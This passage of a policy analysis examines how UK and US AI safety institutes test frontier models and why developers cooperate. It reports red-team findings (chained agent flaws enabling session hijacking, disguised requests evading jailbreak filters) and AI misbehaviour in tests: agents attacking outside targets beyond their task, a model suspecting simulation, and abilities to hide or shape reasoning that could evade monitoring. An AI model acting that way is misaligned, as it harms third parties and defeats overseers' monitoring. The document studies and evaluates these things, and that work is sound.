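Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can see that the institutes' two accounts of o1 give different scores for the same cyber tasks, because both documents are public. A similar error in a classified benchmark could lead the NSA to cover a harmless model or overlook a dangerous one, and only people with clearances could catch it. CAISI's public reports gave outsiders some results to compare, but CAISI has largely stopped issuing them.

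Developers are also in a weak position to dispute their scores. A company may not be allowed to see the questions, and it can't show its score to an outside expert for a second opinion.

External evaluators may lose more. The government can share its assessments with "researchers", but an evaluator without cleared staff would get little beyond a summary. Clearances generally go to citizens, so this affects international teams most. Evaluators also can't tell whether a developer that gave them access during the 30 days would breach the framework, because they haven't read it. This uncertainty could lead a cautious developer to refuse them access even if the text allows it. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptography researchers could lose access to their own work if the government classifies it.

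Allied governments have had the same difficulty. Axios warned in August that they would be left guessing how the framework worked. In September, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. The request resembles the order's sequence, in which the government sees a model before other trusted partners do, but officials haven't publicly tied it to the framework.

Concentrating so much information in one place also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems full of sensitive details about models and cyber threats would attract attackers. Developers and the government have to trust each other's security. The Service also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

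### Separating the rule-maker from the judge

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) focuses on the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch an error. Liu argues that this makes the framework less credible, even if the agency is competent and honest.

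Liu first proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These organisations work mainly for the government under long-term agreements but are not government agencies. The Defense Department would appoint qualified centres to assess the models, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The US government already approves cloud computing services in much the same way. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense but thinks this manageable, since the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

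Unlike most private evaluators, the centres don't depend on developers' money, because their agreements restrict outside work. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would help the centres start quickly, but they also give a centre a reason not to embarrass its sponsor. The plan would work better if a centre could take its disagreements to someone outside the department, such as a congressional committee with the necessary clearances.

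Under the second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This looks easier to defend. Early access to a powerful model could help a company protect its systems and may also be commercially valuable, but the order doesn't say who qualifies, so a hospital network or a small bank can't currently know whether to apply. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing how to attack anyone.

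### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is hard to avoid. A benchmark built from real intelligence could serve as a hacking manual if it leaked. Foreign governments might also learn from a public threshold which attacks the United States finds hardest to stop, and a developer might tune a model to score just below it.

The case for discretion is even stronger for the cryptography findings. If the companies had published their methods at once, attackers could have used them before anybody had replaced the vulnerable encryption. Instead, the companies and the government withheld the details while the NSA publicly urged organisations to switch.

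VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with both the skill and the staff to attack top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. That may underrate the Energy Department's laboratories, but a civilian centre with $10 million a year couldn't do the job alone. A secret test is better than no competent test, if those are the only options.

None of this justifies hiding the framework itself. The White House could classify the questions, scores and thresholds but still publish the rules for taking part, the time limits and any procedure for contesting a decision. It could also publish how many models it reviewed and delayed each year. The o1 test is a precedent for partial disclosure, since the institutes published their cyber results while AISI withheld its biology findings.

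Continued secrecy also makes it harder to improve a procedure that may last. Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the court a Tech Policy Press article by Michelle De Mooy, who warned that a process built on White House discretion could become the permanent way of governing advanced AI without public input. Because the framework was unavailable, Liu had to base proposals for improvement on the order alone, and the public cannot tell whether the framework already contains an outside assessor or criteria for trusted partners.

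## Do developers cooperate because they fear regulation?

Classified help gives developers a reason to work with a government, but AISI was testing unreleased models more than two years before the June 2026 order set up a general procedure for offering such help. Perhaps developers cooperate because they expect something worse if they refuse. Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the prospect that government will legislate or command if voluntary cooperation fails.

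### How a threat can work without a law

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the idea in *Games Real Actors Play* (1997). Companies and interest groups often negotiate knowing that the government could impose a solution they like less if the talks fail. The government may never use this power, but the possibility still affects the negotiations.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, asked whether voluntary arrangements improve policy by themselves or need the prospect of "legislative and executive decisions". Executive decisions matter for AI because a government can pressure a company through contracts, export rules or a phone call without passing a law.

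Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, studied places where governments are too weak to make and enforce binding rules. These governments most need voluntary help, because they can't do the job alone, but they are also the least able to frighten anyone into giving it. A government that can easily impose rules has less need of voluntary help. Cooperation under threat should therefore be most common in between, where a government could probably legislate but would find it slow or expensive.

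Börzel and Risse argue that researchers have overlooked "functional equivalents", meaning pressures that can have the same effect as a threat from the state. For an AI developer, these might include a foreign regulator, a very large customer or the fear of a scandal.

Héritier and Eckert, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, tested the theory on voluntary environmental agreements in European industry. In one case, PVC manufacturers promised around 2000 to recycle more of the plastic and phase out lead additives while the European Commission was considering new rules for it. They found that companies' willingness to regulate themselves depended partly on the threat of legislation. But the manufacturers renewed their programme in 2011, when the Commission still hadn't proposed a general law on PVC. By then they had invested in recycling and were worried about environmental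 campaigners as well as officials. The threat of regulation may help to start cooperation that later continues for other reasons.

### A simple model

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to give an institute early access to a model. Cooperation costs C, mainly in engineers' time, delay and the risk of a leak. It brings direct benefits B, such as learning about a fault before release. A new law would cost the developer L, and its cooperation reduces the probability of that law by d. Cooperation pays if:

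B + d × L > C

Suppose C is £2 million, L is £50 million and d is three percentage points. The threat then gives the developer a £1.5 million incentive to cooperate (3% of £50 million), which is less than the cost of cooperating. The developer will cooperate only if B is more than £0.5 million. These invented numbers illustrate how a threat can influence a decision without being enough to settle it.

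The paradox of weak and strong governments also appears in the model, where the threat is worth most when the government's decision is still open. If a developer thinks a law has only a 1% chance of passing, its cooperation can't reduce that chance by more than one percentage point, so the threat is worth at most £0.5 million. If the government has firmly decided to legislate, cooperation changes nothing and d is zero.

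If a law doesn't pass, every developer avoids it, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Suppose five developers face the costs above and get no direct benefits, and each one that cooperates reduces the probability of a law by three percentage points.

| Developers that cooperate | Fall in probability | Net gain for each that cooperates | Net gain for each that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
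| 5 | 15 points | £5.5 million | None refuse |
| 4 | 12 points | £4 million | £6 million |
| 1 | 3 points | −£0.5 million | £1.5 million |
| 0 | 0 points | None cooperate | £0 |

Each developer is £0.5 million better off refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. But if all five refuse for this reason, each ends up £5.5 million worse off than if they had all cooperated.

Free-riding is probably less of a problem among AI developers than in an industry with hundreds of firms. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a refusal by one of them makes the news. If a single refusal raised the probability of a law by more than four percentage points, the threat of regulation alone would justify the £2 million cost of cooperating. A government can make refusal riskier by asking all the developers at once and publishing the names of those that agree.

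The model also leaves out that cooperation can backfire. In the July 2026 cyber tests in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond its task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The incidents made the British debate about compulsory testing more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI had cooperated with AISI, and the tests gave supporters of a law new evidence. For a developer in that position, d could be negative.

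Developers don't all fear regulation equally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the most outspoken advocates of slowing AI development, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A company that already pays for testing might benefit from a law that bound every developer, because its rivals would have to pay too. Fear of regulation therefore explains Anthropic's cooperation less convincingly than it would explain cooperation by a company that opposes any new rules.

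### Britain's promised bill

Labour politicians raised the prospect of a British law before and after winning the July 2024 election. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said Labour would make developers' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. By April 2025, the government had told a parliamentary committee that it agreed AI needed its own legislation. It said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

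The government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but this was meant to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, so only the binding rules would have threatened them much.

*Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published in November 2026, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for advanced AI and listed AISI's lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps. Ministers had left open the possibility of a law without committing to one. In July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). On 1 December, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reported that Prime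 Minister Andy Burnham had set out four principles, including independent verification, but had not committed to new laws.

AISI's access to models did not shrink for most of the time that this bill was delayed, which suggests that fear of the bill was not the main reason developers cooperated. Google DeepMind signed its three-year memorandum with the British government in December 2025, and Microsoft signed a research agreement with AISI in May 2026. eWeek, citing Narayan's evidence, reported that in July 2026 AISI was still getting early access to the main new models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI did lose access to Mythos 5.1 in September, but pressure for a British law was growing by then, and the White House had asked for the delay in access.

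This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers cooperate only until the threat of a law recedes. But developers plan years ahead, and a bill that ministers have postponed can still return. The public record also covers agreements and named models better than the quality of access, so developers could have become slower or less helpful without outsiders noticing.

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. He warned that a law passed by Britain alone could restrict its access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). On this view, developers have more leverage over Britain than it has over them. The parliamentary committee also acknowledges that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction.

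Reynolds has a point, though a developer that withdrew from Britain would lose its British customers. American developers still sell their models in the European Union, which already has binding rules. The government also gives developers less reason to fear a law when it announces that it is afraid of losing access.

The British threat depends on the state's ability to enforce a law as well as its willingness to pass one. In the October speech, Narayan recalled that early laws against child labour in factories achieved little until Britain created an inspectorate in 1833, which began with four inspectors. By this reasoning, AISI's technical staff make future regulation more believable, even though AISI has no powers of its own. The difference in resources is still enormous. Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service, put worldwide AI spending at more than £2 trillion a year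 and AISI's funding at £80 million, or about £25,000 of AI spending for every pound AISI receives. (Her figure for AISI is higher than the £60 million or so that the Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies.)

### Washington's changing signals

American policy changed more abruptly. An order President Biden issued in 2023 required developers to report their models' safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The White House's proposed national framework for AI would create no new regulator and override state AI laws, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

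OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements with CAISI after the change of government, when they could have abandoned them. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with at least three more developers. This makes it hard to argue that the companies cooperated only because they expected a federal AI law.

Developers may still have had state and European regulation in mind. Some states had already passed AI laws, and a developer that wanted the federal government to override them had a reason to show that federal testing worked. The European Union's rules also gave developers a reason to gain experience with government evaluators.

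The American executive also became more forceful during 2026. Trump signed the order on testing for hacking risks within a month of CAISI's three new agreements, so the companies may have expected it. The administration stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. These actions fit Héritier and Lehmkuhl's version of the theory, which includes executive decisions as well as laws.

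In the dispute over AISI's access to Mythos 5.1, two governments wanted the same model, and Anthropic went along with the government that had already restricted its releases. This is better evidence for the shadow of hierarchy than anything in the history of the British bill. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may have agreed with the White House's security argument or valued the relationship.

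It is also hard to tell why developers joined the testing framework set up under the June order. In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't compare what participants receive with what might happen to a company that stays out.

### The government as a customer

A government can also influence developers by deciding what it buys. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's main purchasing agency. It concerns USAi, a platform where federal staff can try out and use AI tools. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes the platform as a "centralized procurement toolbox". CAISI chooses and interprets tests for the platform and does some of the testing itself, according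 to MeriTalk.

More than 25 federal agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). A developer hoping to sell to all of them has a reason to stay on good terms with CAISI and learn how it tests. In the model, this adds to B. If a developer expects a profit of £20 million from federal sales and thinks that working with CAISI makes those sales five percentage points more likely, cooperation is worth an extra £1 million, twice the £0.5 million the developer needed to make it worthwhile.

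But the memorandum, as publicly described, doesn't make early access to models a condition of sale. GSA presents the partnership as a way to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely, and CAISI would have trouble using it to delay a popular product. The government also has few leading suppliers to choose from, so refusing to buy from one would hurt federal agencies too.

In at least one case, Britain has ruled out letting AISI offer a developer government sales in exchange for access. The British government's memorandum with Google DeepMind has no bearing on bids for public contracts.

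### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised four steps, including stronger internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that "they have to self-police", according to Rugaber and colleagues.

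The signatories also accepted a statement that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which comes close to an open threat of regulation. They signed as calls for tighter controls were growing, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The White House had its own reason to want a deal, because it could then respond to public alarm before the November elections without asking Congress for a law.

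The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

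A public accord among competitors could reduce free-riding because each company can see who else has signed, all face the same deadlines, and the president can embarrass any company that misses them. But Microsoft, which has agreements with both AISI and CAISI, isn't among the six signatories. If the accord makes a law less likely, Microsoft will benefit without having made the same promises.

The deadlines are also easier to meet than they look. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then wait a long time for any findings. None of the dated commitments gives CAISI a role.

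The companies accepted deadlines only after officials followed up, more than two months after the signing. This fits the idea that voluntary promises need some government pressure. But the companies may already have planned many of these steps, in which case the government mainly obtained a public timetable.

### Other reasons to cooperate

Fear of regulation is one of at least five possible explanations for developers' cooperation. Each implies something different about how much access developers would give evaluators if the threat of regulation faded.

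| Explanation | What should happen if the threat fades | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a law | Developers reduce access, especially the most costly or risky kinds | Most access continued, and CAISI gained new agreements |
| Useful findings | Access continues where institutes know something developers don't | Access continued, including to models with reduced safeguards |
| Reputation | Access depends on public concern and press attention | Six companies signed the accord during a period of public alarm |
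| Liability | Access depends on the risk of lawsuits | The public record gives little direct evidence |
| Government sales | Access depends on how much each government buys | CAISI gained agreements after the GSA memorandum, but its first two were older |

Developers may provide versions of their models with safeguards removed because the institutes' findings are useful to them. Handing over such a model is risky, and a company that only wanted to appease officials could offer the ordinary version. Narayan, the minister, told Computer Weekly that AISI works directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems are widely used. He has an interest in making AISI sound useful, but developers have continued to work with it. The benefit to developers should shrink if companies or private evaluators become as good at testing as the institutes.

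Concern for reputation is harder to separate from fear of a law, because public alarm increases both. Before the 2023 summit, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, partly because transparency could increase public trust (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). But a company interested mainly in its image would want people to know that an institute had tested its model, and would care less about publishing the results. OpenAI's report on o1, which mentioned the institutes' tests but not their findings, fits this pattern.

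Liability could encourage or discourage cooperation. A company facing a lawsuit could cite outside testing as evidence that it had been careful, but the same test might prove that it knew about a danger and released the model anyway. The institutes also warned readers not to treat their o1 results as evidence that the model was safe, which limits their value as a defence. In Britain, the parliamentary committee lists inadequate liability as one of its ten gaps, so fear of British courts probably explains little of AISI's access.

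A developer might favour CAISI over AISI because the American government is a much larger customer. The prospect of sales is a weaker explanation for why developers began working with AISI in 2023 and 2024, or why they continued under an agreement that kept testing separate from procurement.

Developers may have more than one reason to cooperate. Fear of a law explains the public promises in the accord better than it explains years of routine testing, which developers seem more likely to do because the findings are useful. The PVC industry's experience suggests that the balance between these reasons can also change over time. Developers that first agreed to tests because politicians were watching may now have staff who know the institutes and value the results.

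AISI's access in 2027 should be a better test. The White House withdrew its request to developers in October, and Reynolds has now argued publicly against a British testing law. If American companies still give AISI early access, fear of British legislation can't be the main reason. If they stop without another request from the White House, the threat of legislation probably mattered more than the record so far suggests.

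## Has institute testing changed what developers release?

If developers let institutes test their models because the findings are useful, those findings should have some effect on the products. In 2024 CAISI, under its earlier name, planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. Such feedback could lead a developer to fix a particular flaw, strengthen its safeguards more generally, delay or restrict a release, or correct a public claim. There is good evidence that developers have fixed flaws and strengthened safeguards in response to institute tests. Evidence that a test has delayed a release is very thin, and there seems to be no public case of a developer correcting a claim because of one.

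### The 2025 safeguard tests

Most of the evidence comes from two posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* covers CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user, and AISI's tests of safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* covers both institutes' tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks.

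| | OpenAI and CAISI | OpenAI and AISI | Anthropic and both institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early access to the product | Unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies, the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models | Unreleased safeguards, models with anything from no protection to full protection, design documents, live filter scores |
| Findings | Two new flaws | More than a dozen detailed reports | Five examples, but no total |
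| Response | Fixed within one business day | Changes to products, policy enforcement and filters | Patches, and one redesign |
| Timing | Apparently after release | From May 2025 through releases in July and August | Before and after release |

CAISI at first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections got in the way. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, which worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer session the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into.

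AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype, which OpenAI strengthened after each round, and their staff met about once a week. Anthropic describes a similar process, with daily contact at critical times. Most of the weaknesses it lists were ways of disguising a harmful request so that the filters missed it. One of them was so general that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack.

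The redesign is the clearest case in which an institute's finding strengthened a safeguard. OpenAI makes a broader claim that is harder to check, reporting AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards were "substantially strengthened" during the work. Near the end, it took sophisticated methods to find an attack that worked across many requests and got past the whole moderation system. The search also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. Neither company published attack success rates from before and after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the safeguards are to defeat.

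The institutes have in effect endorsed the companies' own accounts, which is useful corroboration but adds little to them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI did much the same. Beaumont later wrote that biosecurity testing with the two companies had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", which is consistent with OpenAI's figure of more than a dozen.

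It is also unclear how many of the fixes were in place at release. CAISI seems to have found its two flaws in a product that people were already using, so its testing improved that product after launch. Some of Anthropic's fixes, and probably some of OpenAI's, came before launch, but neither company dates its fixes individually.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI's 2026 tests of hacking ability are harder to connect to a release decision. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* six days later.

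AISI first gave Mythos Preview self-contained tasks in which it had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then gave it ten attempts, of up to 100 million tokens each, at the 32-step attack on a company network that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack three times and was the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't complete the attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control equipment.

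The practice networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The exact scores may also be unreliable, because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI tested a newer version of the model in May. It completed the company network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could easily be chance. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

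None of this appears to have determined how Anthropic released the model. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it already considered the model dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI may have shared its results with Anthropic before then, but its post doesn't give the dates of the tests or mention the decision to restrict access. AISI addressed its advice to organisations that might come under attack, telling them to install security updates and control access to their systems.

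OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offers a rough comparison. UK AISI called it one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Epoch AI relays an argument by sceptics that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but had a very different launch. If the sceptics are right, AISI's scores didn't settle the release decision for either company, and the two made different decisions about models with similar abilities, perhaps because their safeguards or tolerance for risk differed.

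Test scores may matter more to governments than to developers. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even this faster trend. AISI tracks the rate to help governments prepare, and the National Cyber Security Centre uses AISI's work when it advises businesses. A test can therefore be worth running even if it doesn't change how the developer releases the model.

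### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, but it didn't attribute the delays to an institute. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release in September, gives two main reasons. The company's own evaluations suggested Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, and OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

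OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, included AISI's findings. AISI had built a new test of whether a model would attack real software projects that had nothing to do with its task. Models had recently done this, including in an incident during AISI's testing that July. The test gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, so Astra couldn't harm anyone.

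When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and AISI was still investigating whether this suspicion affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the 12% rate is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. In a separate test, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

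AISI also studied how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought. Astra could solve competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning, at a difficulty AISI put at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It followed instructions about how to word its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI concluded that these two abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not have time to finish testing whether it would do so while working as an agent.

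OpenAI didn't dispute this. It also found Astra harder to monitor in its own tests, and cited AISI's result on unwritten reasoning as similar evidence. It released the model anyway. The reason it gave was that, in its own alignment tests, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions.

AISI found that in long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides to users were missing, which could make it hard for customers to monitor Astra. OpenAI published this finding without mentioning a fix.

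### A claim that OpenAI didn't correct

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" two days before the release. On 28 September UK AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra attacked outside software projects more often than previous OpenAI models did. The system card had given AISI's figures for Astra but not for the earlier models, so people who read it at launch couldn't see that this behaviour had become more common.

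OpenAI's "most aligned" claim could still be true overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks by its employees, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a much narrower set of behaviours, as it acknowledged. But "most aligned" is a broad claim, so a reader would want to know about an important exception.

OpenAI revised the card's alignment section on 9 September, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. It made the change nearly three weeks before AISI published its comparison, and doesn't credit AISI in the card's change log. Nor does it withdraw the claim in later entries, including one dated the day after AISI's post. AISI might have influenced the caveat, since it presumably had its results before publishing them, but there is no public evidence that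 it did.

### What system cards disclose

OpenAI has become more open about what the institutes find since its o1 card, which left the results out.

| OpenAI system card | Government tests it cites | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | A joint test by both institutes | That the test took place |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber tests by CAISI and AISI | A separate section on each institute's tests |
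| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI's alignment and monitoring tests | Scores, failures and limitations |

Each of these cards cites at least one government test, but their coverage of CAISI's tests has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* card has a section on CAISI's cyber tests, while the main body of the Astra card cites no CAISI tests. CAISI may still have tested Astra without the results becoming public.

Three cards from one company can't show what the whole industry does. Anthropic's practice is harder to summarise, because its *Voluntary commitments* lists AISI, CAISI and METR among the outside organisations that have tested its models but doesn't include their findings. In November 2025 UK AISI published some of its own findings from alignment tests of three Claude models, including a version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

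A citation alone doesn't show that anyone acted on the test. The mention in the Astra card is more informative than most because it includes results that OpenAI presumably didn't want.

### Would somebody else have found the same problems?

The best evidence that AISI added something comes from comparing its Astra test with one of OpenAI's. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. AISI got a different result when it tested Astra with another kind of temptation, so someone who saw only OpenAI's test might have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

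OpenAI had warned that its result of zero didn't prove Astra would respect every boundary. OpenAI's staff or a nonprofit could have designed a test like AISI's, but AISI had the advantage of having just seen a model do something similar on the institute's own systems.

CAISI also deserves credit for finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own testing had missed. OpenAI says that finding them took a team that understood both conventional hacking and AI agents. OpenAI does not suggest that the team relied on secret intelligence, so a good security company might have found the same flaws.

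AISI's success in 2025 came partly from its access. OpenAI points out that AISI could read the monitoring models' reasoning and didn't have to worry about being banned, and that some of the same failures would have been much harder for ordinary attackers to discover. A private tester with that access might have done as well, but it's less clear that a developer would have granted it. Anthropic shared details of its safeguards with what it calls "trusted government red-teamers", and being part of a government may have helped the institutes earn that trust.

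By 2026 private organisations were doing much of this work and producing findings that a government institute might otherwise have supplied. Four of them tried to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The nonprofit SecureBio tested biological abilities and safeguards, and Apollo Research had three days to look for deception and sabotage. Irregular tested Astra's hacking skills, and the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it didn't break into any fully hardened target.

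Developers can also search for weaknesses on a scale that no institute is likely to match. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests. An institute adds more when it tries something the developer hasn't thought of. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between public bug bounties, which produce many varied reports, and expert teams, which can find subtler problems.

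Another advantage AISI has over a developer's own staff is that it can publish a result the company would rather leave out. A nonprofit can do this too if its agreement with the developer allows it. OpenAI's own tests showed Astra respecting restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it was AISI that told the public Astra had done worse than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulated attacks on outside software.

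### What neither side publishes

The public record probably makes testing look more productive than it is, because developers and institutes both prefer to publish successes. A developer can present itself as responsible by announcing that it fixed a flaw, but has no reason to announce that it ignored a warning. An institute that complains in public may put its access at risk. The companies' 2025 posts name only ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in connection with this work, though AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of that year. For most of the models it tested, there is no public account of whether testing changed anything.

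The institutes may also have more influence than they can reveal. They can't describe an unfixed flaw without helping attackers, and some findings are classified. Small changes from a weekly meeting may never appear in a report. Anthropic credits both institutes with questioning its assumptions about how much evidence it needs and how it monitors models after release. Advice like that could affect many later decisions without producing an identifiable fix. A developer may also do more work on its safeguards because it knows AISI will try to break them.

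Testing may also have influenced releases in ways that were not made public. Tests by CAISI or the NSA may have prompted the US administration's interventions against particular models in 2026, but no public account connects them to an institute's test result.

However, it would be a mistake to assume that hidden influence must be large, because nobody can check that claim and it could excuse any amount of ineffective testing. OpenAI announced that it had delayed Astra, and saying that the delay followed a government warning might have made the company look even more careful. It didn't mention a warning, which is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

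The software industry has a partial answer to this problem. A researcher who finds a security flaw usually reports it privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. UK AISI says that in September 2025 it and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. The institutes could apply it to their own findings by publishing, after a delay, when they reported each serious flaw and when the developer fixed it, without having to describe the attack. Outsiders could then count how many flaws developers fixed before release, after release or not at all.

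## How independent are the institutes, and who checks them?

Outsiders can only count the flaws that developers fix if institutes are free to publish what they find. AISI published at least nine articles between August and October 2026, some unflattering to the companies it tests. During the same period, members of Congress wanted to know why CAISI's reports had stopped. Each institute is part of a government department and has no statute to protect it, so its independence depends partly on how much its government chooses to interfere.

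### CAISI and the White House

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The government fired the first within days of hiring them in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI no longer published reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. CAISI had not resumed the reports by 8 November.

It isn't clear exactly what stopped, or when. CAISI and AISI had published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, and CAISI released its draft on uplift studies in November. The biggest gap in the public record is CAISI's findings on American models. In 2024 it published joint reports on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since the change of administration it has assessed at least four Chinese models, while developers have mostly been the ones to release its findings on American models, as with ChatGPT Agent. Customers of an American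 company therefore tend to learn what CAISI found only if the company tells them.

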